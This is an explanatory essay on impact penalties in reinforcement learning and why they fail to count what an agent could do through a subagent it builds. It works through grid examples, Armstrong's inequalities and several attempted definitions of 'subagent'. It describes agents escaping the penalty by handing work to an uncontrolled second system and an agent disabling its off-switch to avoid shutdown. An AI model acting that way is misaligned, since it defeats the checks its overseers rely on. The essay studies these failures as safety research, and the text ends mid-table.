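# Defining Subagents So That an Impact Penalty Can Count Them

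## How an impact penalty measures an agent's power

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from that reward, and it grows with how much the agent has changed the world or its own power to act on it. AI safety researchers developed several such penalties in the 2010s as a safeguard against badly specified goals. Some of the best-known ones measure power by comparing what the agent could achieve if it changed its behavior now with what it could achieve if it had left things alone. If the agent has set up a second system, a "subagent", this counterfactual comparison can leave out what the two could do together. Fixing this seems to require a definition of "subagent", and nobody has a satisfactory one.

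### States, policies and values

A robot stands on a floor of square tiles, eight moves from a red button. On each turn it can step to a neighbouring tile or stay put. The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot stands and whether anything has touched the button yet. An *action* is what the robot does on one turn. A transition rule gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved. The *reward* is a number that depends on what happens. In this example it is 1 the first time anything touches the button and 0 at every other moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for each situation it can be in, such as "walk straight to the button" or "never move".

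The last part of a Markov decision process is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is eight moves away is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430 now. A robot that wandered and took twelve moves to reach the same button would get 0.9¹² = 0.282. The value of a state, V, is the expected discounted reward under the *best* policy from that state onwards, so V = 0.430 when the button is eight moves away, whatever the robot does next.

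A second quantity, Q, is the value of taking a given action in a given state and following the best policy afterwards. A step towards the button has Q = 0.430, since the best policy would begin with that step. Standing still for a turn wastes one move, so Q = 0.9⁹ = 0.387. A step away wastes two moves, so Q = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.

Most impact penalties compare acting with doing nothing, so they assume a special action called the "no-op", written ∅. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for one turn.

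We can calculate V for button-pressing even if the robot's job is to sweep the floor. V then measures how well the robot would do at pressing the button if it stopped sweeping. A reward function used only for this purpose is an *auxiliary reward*, and its V is the agent's *attainable utility*, which is the expected discounted value of that reward if the agent switched now to the best policy for it.

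### Why subtract a penalty at all

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that look harmless in a weak machine. "Filter spam" is a sensible instruction until the machine is powerful enough to shut down the internet, which also stops spam. The usual remedy is to add prohibitions to the goal, and the list has to grow with the machine's abilities. They propose to leave the goal crude and add a general charge for changing things:

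U = u − μR

Here u is the goal, R measures impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The goal u is bounded and R is unbounded, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited disruption.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, consider a more ordinary case, a robot in a factory. Its designers give it a reward function, watch it make mistakes, correct the function and try again. Most mistakes are tolerable in this process, but not irreversible ones, such as smashing equipment or injuring a worker. An agent that keeps its options open will make fewer irreversible mistakes.

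Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to show why a penalty works better than a ban on irreversible change. A ban would stop an agent from breaking eggs even when someone wants an omelette. With a penalty of the right size, the agent still breaks the eggs, but it walks around a vase rather than knocking it over, because the detour is short.

The right value of μ is hard to find, though. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if μ is lowered step by step from a level at which the AI does nothing, a single step might take the AI straight to dangerous behaviour, with no useful setting in between. Turner later told the podcast AXRP that he had become less excited about impact penalties for very powerful systems, in part because competing firms would each be tempted to lower the penalty a little further. Krakovna, interviewed on the same podcast, doubted that any useful measure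 of impact can do without information about human preferences. These concerns are reasons for modest hopes about impact penalties, with or without subagents.

### The general form

Krakovna and colleagues noticed that several penalties share one skeleton. With the sign turned round, so that a gain comes out positive, it reads:

D = Σₖ wₖ · f( Vₖ(now) − Vₖ(baseline) )

The index k runs over a list of measures, such as a set of auxiliary rewards. Vₖ(now) is the value of the present state by the k-th measure, Vₖ(baseline) is the value by the same measure of another state that represents "no impact", and wₖ is a weight. When Vₖ is an attainable utility, the difference inside the brackets is the agent's *excess power* for that reward. The designer multiplies D by a scaling constant and subtracts the result from the task reward on every turn.

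The function f determines which differences are penalized. Suppose the only measure is the button reward and the baseline is the robot's starting position, where V = 0.430. V is 0.590 when the robot is five moves from the button, a gain of 0.160, and 0.349 when it is ten moves away, a loss of 0.082.

| Choice of f | What it penalises | Penalty five moves away | Penalty ten moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
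| max(0, x) | gains only | 0.160 | 0 |
| max(0, −x) | losses only | 0 | 0.082 |
| \|x\| | both | 0.160 | 0.082 |

So the same walk can be free or costly according to a choice that looks like a technicality.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began work. This baseline works well when only the agent changes things, but otherwise it leads the agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a miniature sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and a penalty that compares the present with the start counts this loss against the agent. Agents whose penalty measured lost options or changes in attainable utility against this baseline took the dish off the belt.

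The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the agent's penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They suggest sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, so that this outcome is a real possibility with a definite probability.

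This baseline has its own flaw. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later turn. The agent can earn the reward with the smallest penalty by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt, as agents in the experiments did.

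Turner and colleagues therefore used *stepwise inaction*, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last turn, with everything before that unchanged. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it, so no continuing penalty remains for it to reduce through later actions.

When f penalises both gains and losses, the two baselines give different penalties if the robot walks two tiles towards the button and stops. Its attainable utility rises from 0.430 to 0.478 after the first step and to 0.531 after the second. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty is 0.048 after the first step, then 0.101 after the second and on every turn the robot stands still. Under stepwise inaction, it is 0.048, then 0.053, then zero, because an agent that does nothing incurs no stepwise penalty, whatever it did earlier.

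The stepwise rule alone can miss delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one turn later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. A *rollout* fixes this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing for several turns, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, and comparing the results. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state.

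Even so, doing nothing is an unreliable baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where taking no action means crashing at the next bend. Against that baseline, spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty, since the crash would have spilt it too. In the AXRP interview with Turner, the host, Daniel Filan, described a robot that opens a door on its way out, letting in wind that will wreck the room unless the robot shuts the door. Shutting it departs from doing nothing, so the robot is penalized for the action that would prevent the damage. Turner had no clean solution. The real world also lacks the built-in no-op action that toy environments have, as Krakovna said in her own interview.

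### Three penalties

Armstrong and Levinstein gave their first proposal the nickname *twenty billion questions*. The designer picks an enormous and miscellaneous list of facts about the world; their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every item count as the same world. The AI then estimates how probable each complete set of answers is if it was turned on (X) and if it was not (¬X), and the penalty is the largest gap:

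R = max over w of | P(w | X) − P(w | ¬X) |

where w stands for one complete set of answers. Nobody need care about the air pressure in Dhaka for its own sake. The bet is that a machine cannot gain great power without disturbing something on a list that long. They concede that a machine which already had such power could set all the variables to their expected values, so the list has to catch it early. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post from a later discussion of these penalties, describes the method more simply, as the difference in the expected values of many variables. In that form it fits the general formula, with Vₖ as the expected value of the k-th variable.

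*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, replaces facts with options. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

where π is the agent's policy, N is the number of turns it takes to get from x to y, and E means the average over chance events. This is the button calculation again: from eight moves away, with γ = 0.9, the reachability of standing on the button is 0.430. The penalty goes through all the states of the world, notes by how much each has become less reachable than it was from the baseline, and takes the average. States that have become easier to reach do not enter, so f is max(0, −x).

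An older method based the penalty only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act therefore incurred the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking more. Averaging reachability over all states makes the penalty larger when an act rules out more states. For example, pushing a box into a corner where nobody can move it again incurs a larger penalty than swapping places with the box, because it rules out more future arrangements.

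*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, each with its own Q. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent's working reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The comparison with ∅ in the same state is called the stepwise baseline. SCALE is commonly the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the size of the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The parameter λ sets how strict the penalty is.

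With the button as the only auxiliary reward, a step towards it raises Q from 0.387 to 0.430. The penalty is 0.043, or 0.111 after scaling. A step away has a penalty of 0.039, or 0.100 after scaling, and standing still has none. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the robot loses about 0.074 of reward for the step towards the button and 0.067 for the step away.

AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, even though a gain could make the robot better able to do what people want. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utility for nearly every reward. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Subagents and impact measures*, a set of summary tables from the same later discussion, states that attainable utility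 was meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability was meant to make sure the agent kept enough.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues drew theirs that way and found in one of their test worlds that five were enough, which suggests that the ability to do one thing usually travels with the ability to do others. (A later variant, for which this report has a place further on, uses the agent's own reward instead.)

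In early trials on five small grid worlds from 2019, AUP with rollouts behaved well in all five, while the original form of relative reachability failed in two. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the baseline and the choice of f. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scores and adjusts λ while the system runs, to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

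### Whose abilities count

Philosophers of language call words like "I" and "here" indexical because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. An *indexical penalty* is defined in terms of what a particular agent could do, so a description of the world alone does not settle it. Relative reachability and AUP are both indexical, but twenty billion questions is not, because it uses quantities like the air pressure in Dhaka, which are the same whichever agent we consider.

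Suppose a wheel falls off the robot while it is eight moves from the button. If the designer's list includes only whether anything has touched the button, and nothing was going to touch it, a penalty of the twenty-billion-questions kind stays at zero. But the robot's attainable utility for the button drops from 0.430 to zero, and an indexical penalty on losses counts the whole drop. The reward is the same whatever touches the button, but V measures how well this particular robot could get it touched, which makes the penalty indexical.

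Filan suggested to Turner that measuring the robot's abilities is a strange way to protect people, who presumably care about their own. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason, since designers know what actions a robot has available, but nobody knows how to write down a human's. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly things can go for them. He granted that the robot's abilities can differ from people's, as with a robot that could drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

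What V leaves out is plainer when its definition is written in full:

Vₖ(s) = max over π of vₖ(s, π)

where vₖ(s, π) is the expected discounted amount of the k-th reward if the agent follows policy π from state s. The maximum has real consequences even with one robot alone in the room. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two turns, with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every turn it stays on. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch at once has a Q of 10. Doing nothing at once ought to score far lower, since a passive agent is about to be shut down. By their calculation it scores 9, because Q assumes that after one idle turn the agent will follow the best policy for staying on, and that policy disables the switch on the next turn. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, where a comparison with actual shutdown would have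 made it 10.

The maximum is taken over every policy the agent might follow, including ones it never will. Everything else, including the belt, the wind, the hungry customer and any other machine on the floor, is part of the transition rule, which stays the same while π varies. These things may respond to what the robot does, but only in the way the rule already fixes. The value of 0.430 for a robot eight moves from the button is therefore a maximum over everything that robot could do, with the way the rest of the world responds held fixed, even for a machine that the robot built itself.

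## Why the penalty misses what a second system could do

Suppose a second robot is crossing the same tiled floor on another errand. It is one move from the red button, while the first robot is still eight moves away. The second robot will pass the button without touching it, and nothing the first robot does can change its course.

The inaction baseline compares the present state with a floor on which the second robot never appeared, where the first robot's attainable utility is 0.430. In the present state, the first robot's best way to get the button touched is still to walk over to it itself, so its attainable utility is again 0.430. Its excess power is therefore zero, and so is every penalty computed from it.

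Yet the two robots together could get the button touched on the next move. The second robot would only have to turn aside, and the reward would then be worth 0.9. Against the same baseline, the pair's *joint excess power* is 0.9 − 0.430 = 0.470, which no term of the penalty measures.

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed twenty billion questions with Levinstein, analyzed this gap in a series of posts in early 2020. He argued that a penalty on gained power starts out as the instruction "never have the power to do this", which covers what could happen if the agent changed its policy, whatever the agent actually does. Once there is a second system, the instruction weakens to "never do this", which covers only what actually happens. The second robot complies with this weaker instruction on every turn, even while it stands right beside the button.

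Power over a button on a floor is harmless, so Armstrong also gave an example with more at stake. In *Appendix*, a robot works in a long corridor lined with glowing squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport from then on. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that no robot can reach on foot, so attainable utility measures how close the robot is to being able to teleport. Under a heavy penalty, a robot working alone zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest square. But if a second robot steps on a square while the first stays two moves from one, the first robot's attainable utility can stay the same, leaving the penalty at zero even though the second robot can now go anywhere.

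### The agent's maximum and the pair's maximum

Let A be the first robot and S the second. The calculation depends on S only through its *response function* σ, the fixed rule that gives S's policy for each policy of A. If A follows the policy π_A, S follows σ(π_A). In the button example, σ is constant because S passes the button whatever A does.

Write vₖ(s, [π_A, π_S]) for the expected discounted amount of the k-th auxiliary reward when the two follow those policies from the present state s, and Vₖ(s′) for the attainable utility in the baseline state. The agent's excess power is

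Pₖ(A) = max over π_A of vₖ(s, [π_A, σ(π_A)]) − Vₖ(s′)

and the joint excess power is

Pₖ(A,S) = max over π_A and π_S of vₖ(s, [π_A, π_S]) − Vₖ(s′)

The baseline term is the same number in both lines. They differ only in what varies. In the first, A's policy ranges over everything A could do and S's policy follows from it through σ. In the second, both policies range freely. With two choices for each robot, the possible values are these:

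| | S passes the button | S turns aside to touch it |
|---|---|---|
| A walks to the button | 0.430 | 0.9 |
| A stays where it is | 0 | 0.9 |

Since σ is constant, the first maximum ranges over only the column in which S passes by, where the largest value is 0.430. The second maximum ranges over the whole table, where the largest value is 0.9.

The pair's figure can never be the smaller of the two. Any combination that the first maximum considers has the form [π_A, σ(π_A)]. The second maximum considers that combination as well, since σ(π_A) is one of the policies S could follow. Adding further combinations to a search cannot lower the best value in it, so

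Pₖ(A,S) ≥ Pₖ(A)

for every auxiliary reward. The two are equal when some policy of A already leads, through σ, to the best joint result.

A's excess power equals the pair's if S immediately does whatever A calls out. A can then order S onto the button, and under σ, S touches it on the next move. A's own attainable utility is therefore 0.9 and its excess power is 0.470, so the penalty misses nothing. If S obeyed only half the time, A could call out the order and start walking in case S ignored it. That would be worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.430 = 0.665, and A's excess power would be 0.235, half the pair's.

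So the gap depends on how much control the agent has given up. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of work on impact penalties, Naiff and Goel (2023) state that Armstrong's result holds only if the agent does not control the second system once that system begins to act. Otherwise, the second system's actions count as the agent's own. They judge this condition too loose to offer much protection. Perversely, a gains penalty is also 0.470 for a helper that the robot can direct at will but zero for an equally capable one that it cannot call back, although most people would worry more about the second.

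A reader of *Appendix* suggested that the problem arises because the agent has a special place in its own calculation. The agent imagines changing its own goal but treats the second system as known. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the problem.

### Penalties on lost power

Whether the gap matters depends on the function f, which determines whether the penalty falls on gains, on losses or on both. Let D(A) be the penalty a designer can compute, from the agent's own excess power, and let D(A,S) be the one the designer would like to compute, from joint excess power:

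D(A) = Σₖ wₖ · f( Pₖ(A) )

D(A,S) = Σₖ wₖ · f( Pₖ(A,S) )

In Armstrong's terms, a penalty *extends* to the pair if D(A,S) ≤ D(A). An agent that keeps D(A) low then also keeps D(A,S) low, even though nobody has computed D(A,S).

Take losses first. Here f(x) = max(0, −x), which never rises when x rises, because more excess power means less of a loss. For every k we know that Pₖ(A,S) ≥ Pₖ(A), and therefore

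f( Pₖ(A,S) ) ≤ f( Pₖ(A) )

Multiplying each line by its weight, which is never negative, and adding them up gives D(A,S) ≤ D(A). The penalty extends.

This proof holds for any choice of auxiliary rewards. It covers relative reachability, whose rewards are for reaching particular states, and it would also cover attainable utility if the penalty applied only to losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can combine either measure with either choice of f. The proof also treats the baseline value as a fixed number, so it works for both the starting-state and inaction baselines.

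To illustrate the inequality, suppose the first robot has lost its wheels and is stuck eight moves from the button. The baseline value is still 0.430, because the robot has its wheels in the baseline state. S is again one move from the button, except in the last row, where S has reached it.

| Second robot | Attainable utility of the first robot | Loss penalty, first robot alone | Loss penalty, pair |
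|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the button whatever happens | 0 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Obeys the first robot | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Has already touched the button | 0 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

In the first row, the stranded robot can do nothing about the button and incurs the full penalty, even though the pair could get the button touched immediately. The computed penalty is stricter than the one the designer wanted. In the second row, the robot has lost its wheels but can still give the order, and neither penalty applies.

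The last row covers the case in which S goes to the button of its own accord. While S is on its way, the stranded robot's attainable utility is high, since it only has to wait. But only the first touch is rewarded, so nothing more is attainable afterward. In the baseline state nobody has touched the button, so the loss of 0.430 recurs on every later turn. Armstrong concluded from a similar example that an agent that cripples itself cannot make up for the loss through a machine it doesn't control. It can do so through an obedient machine, in which case the two together really have kept the ability.

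Subagents do not break a relative reachability penalty directly, but Naiff and Goel caution that they allow the agent to gain power, and a sufficiently powerful agent can cause great changes while keeping every option it had before. In an extension of the button example, an agent with an obedient helper one move from the button has an attainable utility of 0.9, far above the inaction baseline of 0.430. If the agent blocked the direct way to the button, the helper would have to take an eight-move detour, and the agent's attainable utility would fall back to 0.430. That is no loss relative to the baseline, but anyone else who used the direct way would be worse off.

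The algebra is correct, but it guarantees only that the pair keeps its abilities, not that the world around the pair stays the same.

### Penalties on gained power

With f(x) = max(0, x), the penalty falls on gains, and the same argument gives a bound in the wrong direction. Since f never decreases as x increases, Pₖ(A,S) ≥ Pₖ(A) implies f(Pₖ(A,S)) ≥ f(Pₖ(A)), so D(A,S) is at least as large as D(A). Keeping the computed penalty D(A) low therefore doesn't limit the wanted penalty D(A,S). In the button example, D(A) is zero and D(A,S) is 0.470.

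Something does remain under control. Let π be the policy that A in fact follows. Since the maximum in Pₖ(A) runs over all of A's policies, including π,

vₖ(s, [π, σ(π)]) − Vₖ(s′) ≤ Pₖ(A)

The left side is the reward that the two systems are on course to produce, minus the baseline value. Because f is nondecreasing, a penalty computed from the left side can be no larger than D(A). If the pair were going to produce a lot of the k-th reward, D(A) would have to be large too. The penalty therefore limits what the two systems do, but the inequality has no term for what they are able to do.

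In a simple example, S approaches the button on a fixed course while A stays eight moves away. We can compare a course that ends on the button with one that leads past it.

| Distance of S from the button | A's excess power if S will touch the button | A's excess power if S will pass it | Joint excess power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 moves | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 3 moves | 0.299 | 0 | 0.299 |
| 1 move | 0.470 | 0 | 0.470 |

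If S is going to touch the button, A's best policy for the button reward is to stand and wait, so A's attainable utility and the penalty both rise as S gets nearer. If S is going to pass the button without touching it, A's attainable utility doesn't change, even though the pair has the same power in both cases. A heavy penalty therefore still keeps a second robot with a task on the far side of the room from touching the button, but lets it get arbitrarily close.

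Armstrong made the contrast clearer with a different auxiliary reward, which is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The first robot is penalized for gaining power whenever it crosses the button, even if it intends to stop there for exactly two turns, because its attainable utility assumes the best policy for the reward, which would leave after one turn. A second robot whose fixed course includes a two-turn stop produces no reward, so its stop does not change the first robot's attainable utility and the penalty does not count it.

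An agent would have a reason to exploit this difference. In Armstrong's main example, the robot's task is to get a blue button touched, and the short way there leads too close to the red one. To avoid all penalties, the robot has to take a winding corridor that takes 28 turns, while a second robot could take the short way in nine. At γ = 0.9, the task reward is worth 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 by the long way and 0.9⁹ = 0.387 by the short one. The second robot is the better choice as long as setting it up takes fewer than 19 turns and carries no penalty of its own. In a variant where even the long way comes near the red button, the robot incurs some penalty whenever it does the task itself, but it can avoid the penalty entirely by leaving the task to the second robot.

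This is an argument about incentives in a grid with one auxiliary reward. A real designer would use many auxiliary rewards, and a second system would have to avoid producing too much of any of them. Armstrong accepted that this imposes many constraints, but he thought it quite likely that a capable system could satisfy them all because, unlike a simple device, an intelligent system can adjust to many conditions at once. He had no general proof. His case rests on the inequalities, some worked examples and the absence of any result that rules such a system out.

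With a second system present, what remains of the gains penalty resembles twenty billion questions. In the discussion of *Appendix*, Armstrong paraphrased the original penalty as an instruction not to let the expected value of a reward change, on the assumption that the agent will do its best to maximize that reward. The second system removes that assumption, which leaves only an instruction not to let the expected value change or, with some baselines, no instruction at all.

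This is more of a worry because the auxiliary rewards don't do the job of the long list in twenty billion questions. Five random rewards were enough for attainable utility preservation in one test world, and five numbers that must not rise are a poor substitute for an enormous inventory of the planet. A reader of *Appendix* objected to the comparison, saying that there could be very many auxiliary rewards, such as every linear function of the pixels in the agent's camera. A set that rich would restrict conduct far more tightly, but it would still restrict only conduct.

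### Penalties on both

Attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value, which penalizes gains and losses alike. For any number x,

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and at most one of the two terms is above zero. The penalty is therefore the sum of a gains penalty and a losses penalty, and the two results above apply to the two parts. The losses part extends to the pair, so the pair cannot become too weak. The gains part limits only what the pair actually produces.

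Armstrong compared the outcome to a person whose auxiliary reward is the amount of cash in his pocket. He keeps the amount low by spending it, but carries a bank card so that he could always draw more. This satisfies the rules against having too much cash in practice and against being unable to get it, but no rule limits how much he could withdraw.

Unfortunately for attainable utility preservation, the gains part does not extend, and Turner and colleagues included that part to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. A designer could drop it and use attainable utility with a losses-only f, which would extend to any pair, but this would remove the protection against shutdown avoidance even for an agent working alone.

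A comment on Armstrong's summary observed that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation formally have the same problem, because under either penalty a second system can increase the pair's power undetected. This defeats the purpose of attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit power, but not that of relative reachability.

### How much of this is the baseline's fault

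Everything so far has assumed the inaction baseline, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. The problem is worse with stepwise inaction, because an agent that does nothing incurs no stepwise penalty, at least in a deterministic world. Once a second system is at work, the agent can stand still forever and incur no further penalty whatever the second system does, even if the second robot touches the button or takes it apart.

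The agent can still incur penalties only while it sets up the second system, and Armstrong found that those penalties could be zero in his examples.

His first posts concentrated on the measures of power. Krakovna then asked whether the stepwise baseline might be the entire cause of the problem. She expected attainable utility to avoid it under the inaction baseline, as relative reachability does. She also suspected that twenty billion questions, which doesn't refer to any agent's abilities, would still have the problem under the stepwise baseline.

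Armstrong answered that the baseline was a large part of the cause but not all of it. She was right about twenty billion questions. The list of facts is no help if the two states being compared are always the same, but with the inaction baseline it works again, whichever machine makes the changes. She was only half right about attainable utility, because the inaction baseline fixes the part of the penalty that covers losses, while the part that covers gains still limits only conduct.

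| Penalty | With stepwise inaction | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical, such as twenty billion questions | No effect once the second system is active | Unchanged by a second system |
| Indexical, on losses, such as relative reachability | No effect once the second system is active | Extends to the pair |
| Indexical, on gains | No effect once the second system is active | Limits what the pair does, not what it could do |
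| Indexical, on both, such as attainable utility preservation | No effect once the second system is active | Extends for losses; limits only conduct for gains |

The stepwise column describes the baseline without rollouts, and a comment on the posts objected that this was hardly a fair test. Without rollouts, that baseline misses every delayed effect, whether or not there is a subagent. With rollouts, the calculation compares how the world would unfold if the agent set up the second system and then did nothing with how it would unfold without that system. Any effect the second system has on an auxiliary reward then counts against the agent when it sets the system up.

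The same commenter proposed that designers take advantage of this by adding an auxiliary reward that any second system was bound to affect, such as one for being in any state other than the original state. If nothing would have happened without the second system, its first action moves the world out of the original state and the penalty applies. Armstrong replied that choosing such rewards in general would require knowing what a subagent is. The commenter disagreed, arguing that designers need only recognize the original state, not sort the other states into those with subagents and those without.

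The commenter seems to have been right on that narrow point, at least for a world that doesn't change when the agent does nothing. But the commenter accepted another of Armstrong's objections, that the penalty for a second system has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job safely. The designer will have set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, so an agent that would incur a modest penalty on each of a hundred turns of safe work may prefer a single penalty at the start.

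Both sides of this exchange recognized that rollouts also turn the stepwise baseline into something close to an inaction baseline that begins when the second system does. That is better than no penalty, and it moves attainable utility preservation from one column of the table to the other, but it does not help in the button example. There, the second robot walks past the button in the rollout, and the first robot's attainable utility is 0.430 at every step of both the rollout and the comparison world. The penalty therefore still misses the joint excess power of 0.470.

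The answer to Krakovna's question is therefore that a better baseline restores a limit on what the second system does, but limiting what the two systems could do requires changing the maximum.

### The counterfactual that Armstrong wanted

As the formula for joint excess power shows, the penalty should let the second system's policy vary along with the agent's when it calculates what the agent could have achieved. The agent and its subagent together have the power to get the button touched, and a calculation that varied both policies would give 0.9. Armstrong wanted designers to be able to use D(A,S) directly, but said they can't because they would first have to identify and define subagents.

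The formula needs two things that no one has supplied. The first is a choice of which part of the world counts as S, with the policies of everything else held fixed. If the policies of everything varied, the maximum would include what people could achieve, and the agent would incur a penalty whenever it made its owner more capable. The second is a set of policies for S to vary over. This seems unproblematic for a robot, but Armstrong noted that a boulder rolling past the button could serve the agent equally well, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a boulder to have followed another policy.

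In the discussion he went further and said he felt that the general problem of identifying subagents was unsolvable. He also saw subagents as one case of a broader problem, because an agent can create the same gap without a second system, by restricting its own future actions. Naiff and Goel likewise call the subagent a symptom, and their example is an agent that talks a human into doing what it wants.

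Commenting on *Appendix*, Turner wrote that an agent can apparently make the formal measurement of its power stop tracking the power it really has, and he called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". But his conclusion was more hopeful, because he thought it plausible that researchers can define an agent's own power cleanly, in a way that holds up when a system is built around it. He compared the problem to the easier form of *wireheading*, in which an agent gets high reward by tampering with how its reward is calculated. That problem comes from a design choice, which can be removed without specifying human values. If he was right, researchers need to define the first robot's power, and a good enough definition would count the second robot's abilities without anyone having to decide whether that robot is a subagent.

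## What a definition of subagent must include and exclude

Until someone supplies the clean definition of power that Turner hoped for, designers who want to use joint excess power have to specify which parts of the world count as S. The several definitions that everyday language suggests each fail on cases Armstrong described, and those failures show fairly precisely what a better definition has to do.

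### Other uses of the word

Writers on psychology and human values sometimes describe a person as made up of subagents, such as one that wants to finish an essay and another that wants to go to bed. These subagents pose no difficulty for an impact penalty. They share one body, so a maximum over everything the body could do already includes whatever any of them could bring about.

Programmers use "subagent" for a worker process. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference*, which explains the load AI agents place on servers, describes a main agent that launches one or more subagents and later uses their results. Willison (2025), a software developer, had a coding assistant divide the documentation of a program's page templates among several subagents. They worked in parallel for one to two minutes each, and the assistant produced a single file at the end.

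A log of launched workers is a poor list of subagents because it covers only what the agent started through the official command. A contractor hired by email would not appear on it. Most of the workers it does list are harmless for the purposes of the impact penalty, because the main agent can direct them and its own attainable utility therefore includes what they could do.

In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, and a subagent is someone the agent appoints to do part of that work. This is closer to the definition an impact penalty needs, since the law also has to decide when one party must answer for another. But the legal definition relies on an appointment, which a court can look for in letters and contracts, and a robot can start another robot without appointing it to anything.

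For an impact penalty, a subagent is provisionally a system whose conduct an agent has arranged and whose abilities should count as the agent's own. This definition depends almost entirely on the words "arranged" and "should", and an agent can't calculate either of them as they stand. The prefix "sub" is also misleading, because in Armstrong's most extreme case the subagent physically contains the agent and is under fewer restrictions. A definition therefore can't assume that a subagent is smaller, weaker or lower in rank than the agent it serves.

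### Four everyday criteria

Armstrong's hard cases from 2015 are a corporation, scattered pieces of code, an employee, a meme (an idea that spreads as people copy it from one another) and some rocks with water running through them. In 2020 he added the boulder that rolls past the red button. The rocks are less fanciful than they sound, because a watermill is roughly such an arrangement, and a big enough network of channels and gates could in principle carry out calculations.

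The most natural criterion is that the agent *made* the second system, but this excludes some subagents and includes far too much else, such as bread the agent baked. It correctly covers a corporation the agent founded and code it wrote. It misses the employee, and would also miss a robot the agent bought or borrowed, because the agent made neither.

We could loosen "made" to "caused to behave as it does", which would cover the employee and the borrowed robot, but it would be hard to keep this criterion from covering much more. In an early essay, Turner doubted that there was a real difference in responsibility between starting a forest fire directly and setting off a chain of tiny events that ends in one, if the person foresaw the outcome in both cases. He suggested that we regard some effects as out of our hands largely because we can't predict them. As an agent got better at predicting,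 it would have fewer such effects, so the loosened criterion would count more and more of the world as its subagent.

Defining a subagent by present control selects the wrong systems, though people tend to choose this criterion when they think of the law or the workplace. The definition would include an obedient second robot, which the penalty already covers, and exclude one that the first robot cannot call back, which the penalty does not cover.

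Past control is a better criterion. In a separate discussion of impact measures, a researcher who had worked on corrigibility (the property of letting people correct or switch off a system) described control over an agent's future reward function as a form of power, because it gives indirect power over whatever resources that agent controls. Past control fits the case of a programmer who writes a robot's goal and then walks away. But it fits the case of someone who pushes a boulder even better, because the push completely determines the boulder's course.

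A third possibility is that a subagent *shares the agent's goal*. An employee usually doesn't, since he works for his wages, and the boulder has no goal to share. But a well-designed cleaning robot has the goal of a clean floor because its owner wants one, so this definition would count the owner as the robot's subagent. More fundamentally, the criterion doesn't match what the penalty measures, which is power over auxiliary rewards, such as getting the red button touched. These rewards are normally not the goal of either system, and the second robot could reach the red button quickly whatever its goal.

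The remaining criterion is that a subagent *plans and reacts* rather than just moving. A corporation does this, and an employee certainly does. But Armstrong pointed out that the second system might have no brain and simply go straight ahead. It is physically impossible for his boulder to turn towards the button, because its momentum fixes its path. It is just as impossible for the robot, because its path is fixed by a program that runs on physical parts. Armstrong asked what the difference was but did not answer.

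The table applies the four criteria to his cases. The last row adds a person whom a definition clearly ought to leave out.

| Case | Did the agent make it? | Does the agent control it? | Does it share the agent's goal? | Does it plan and react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
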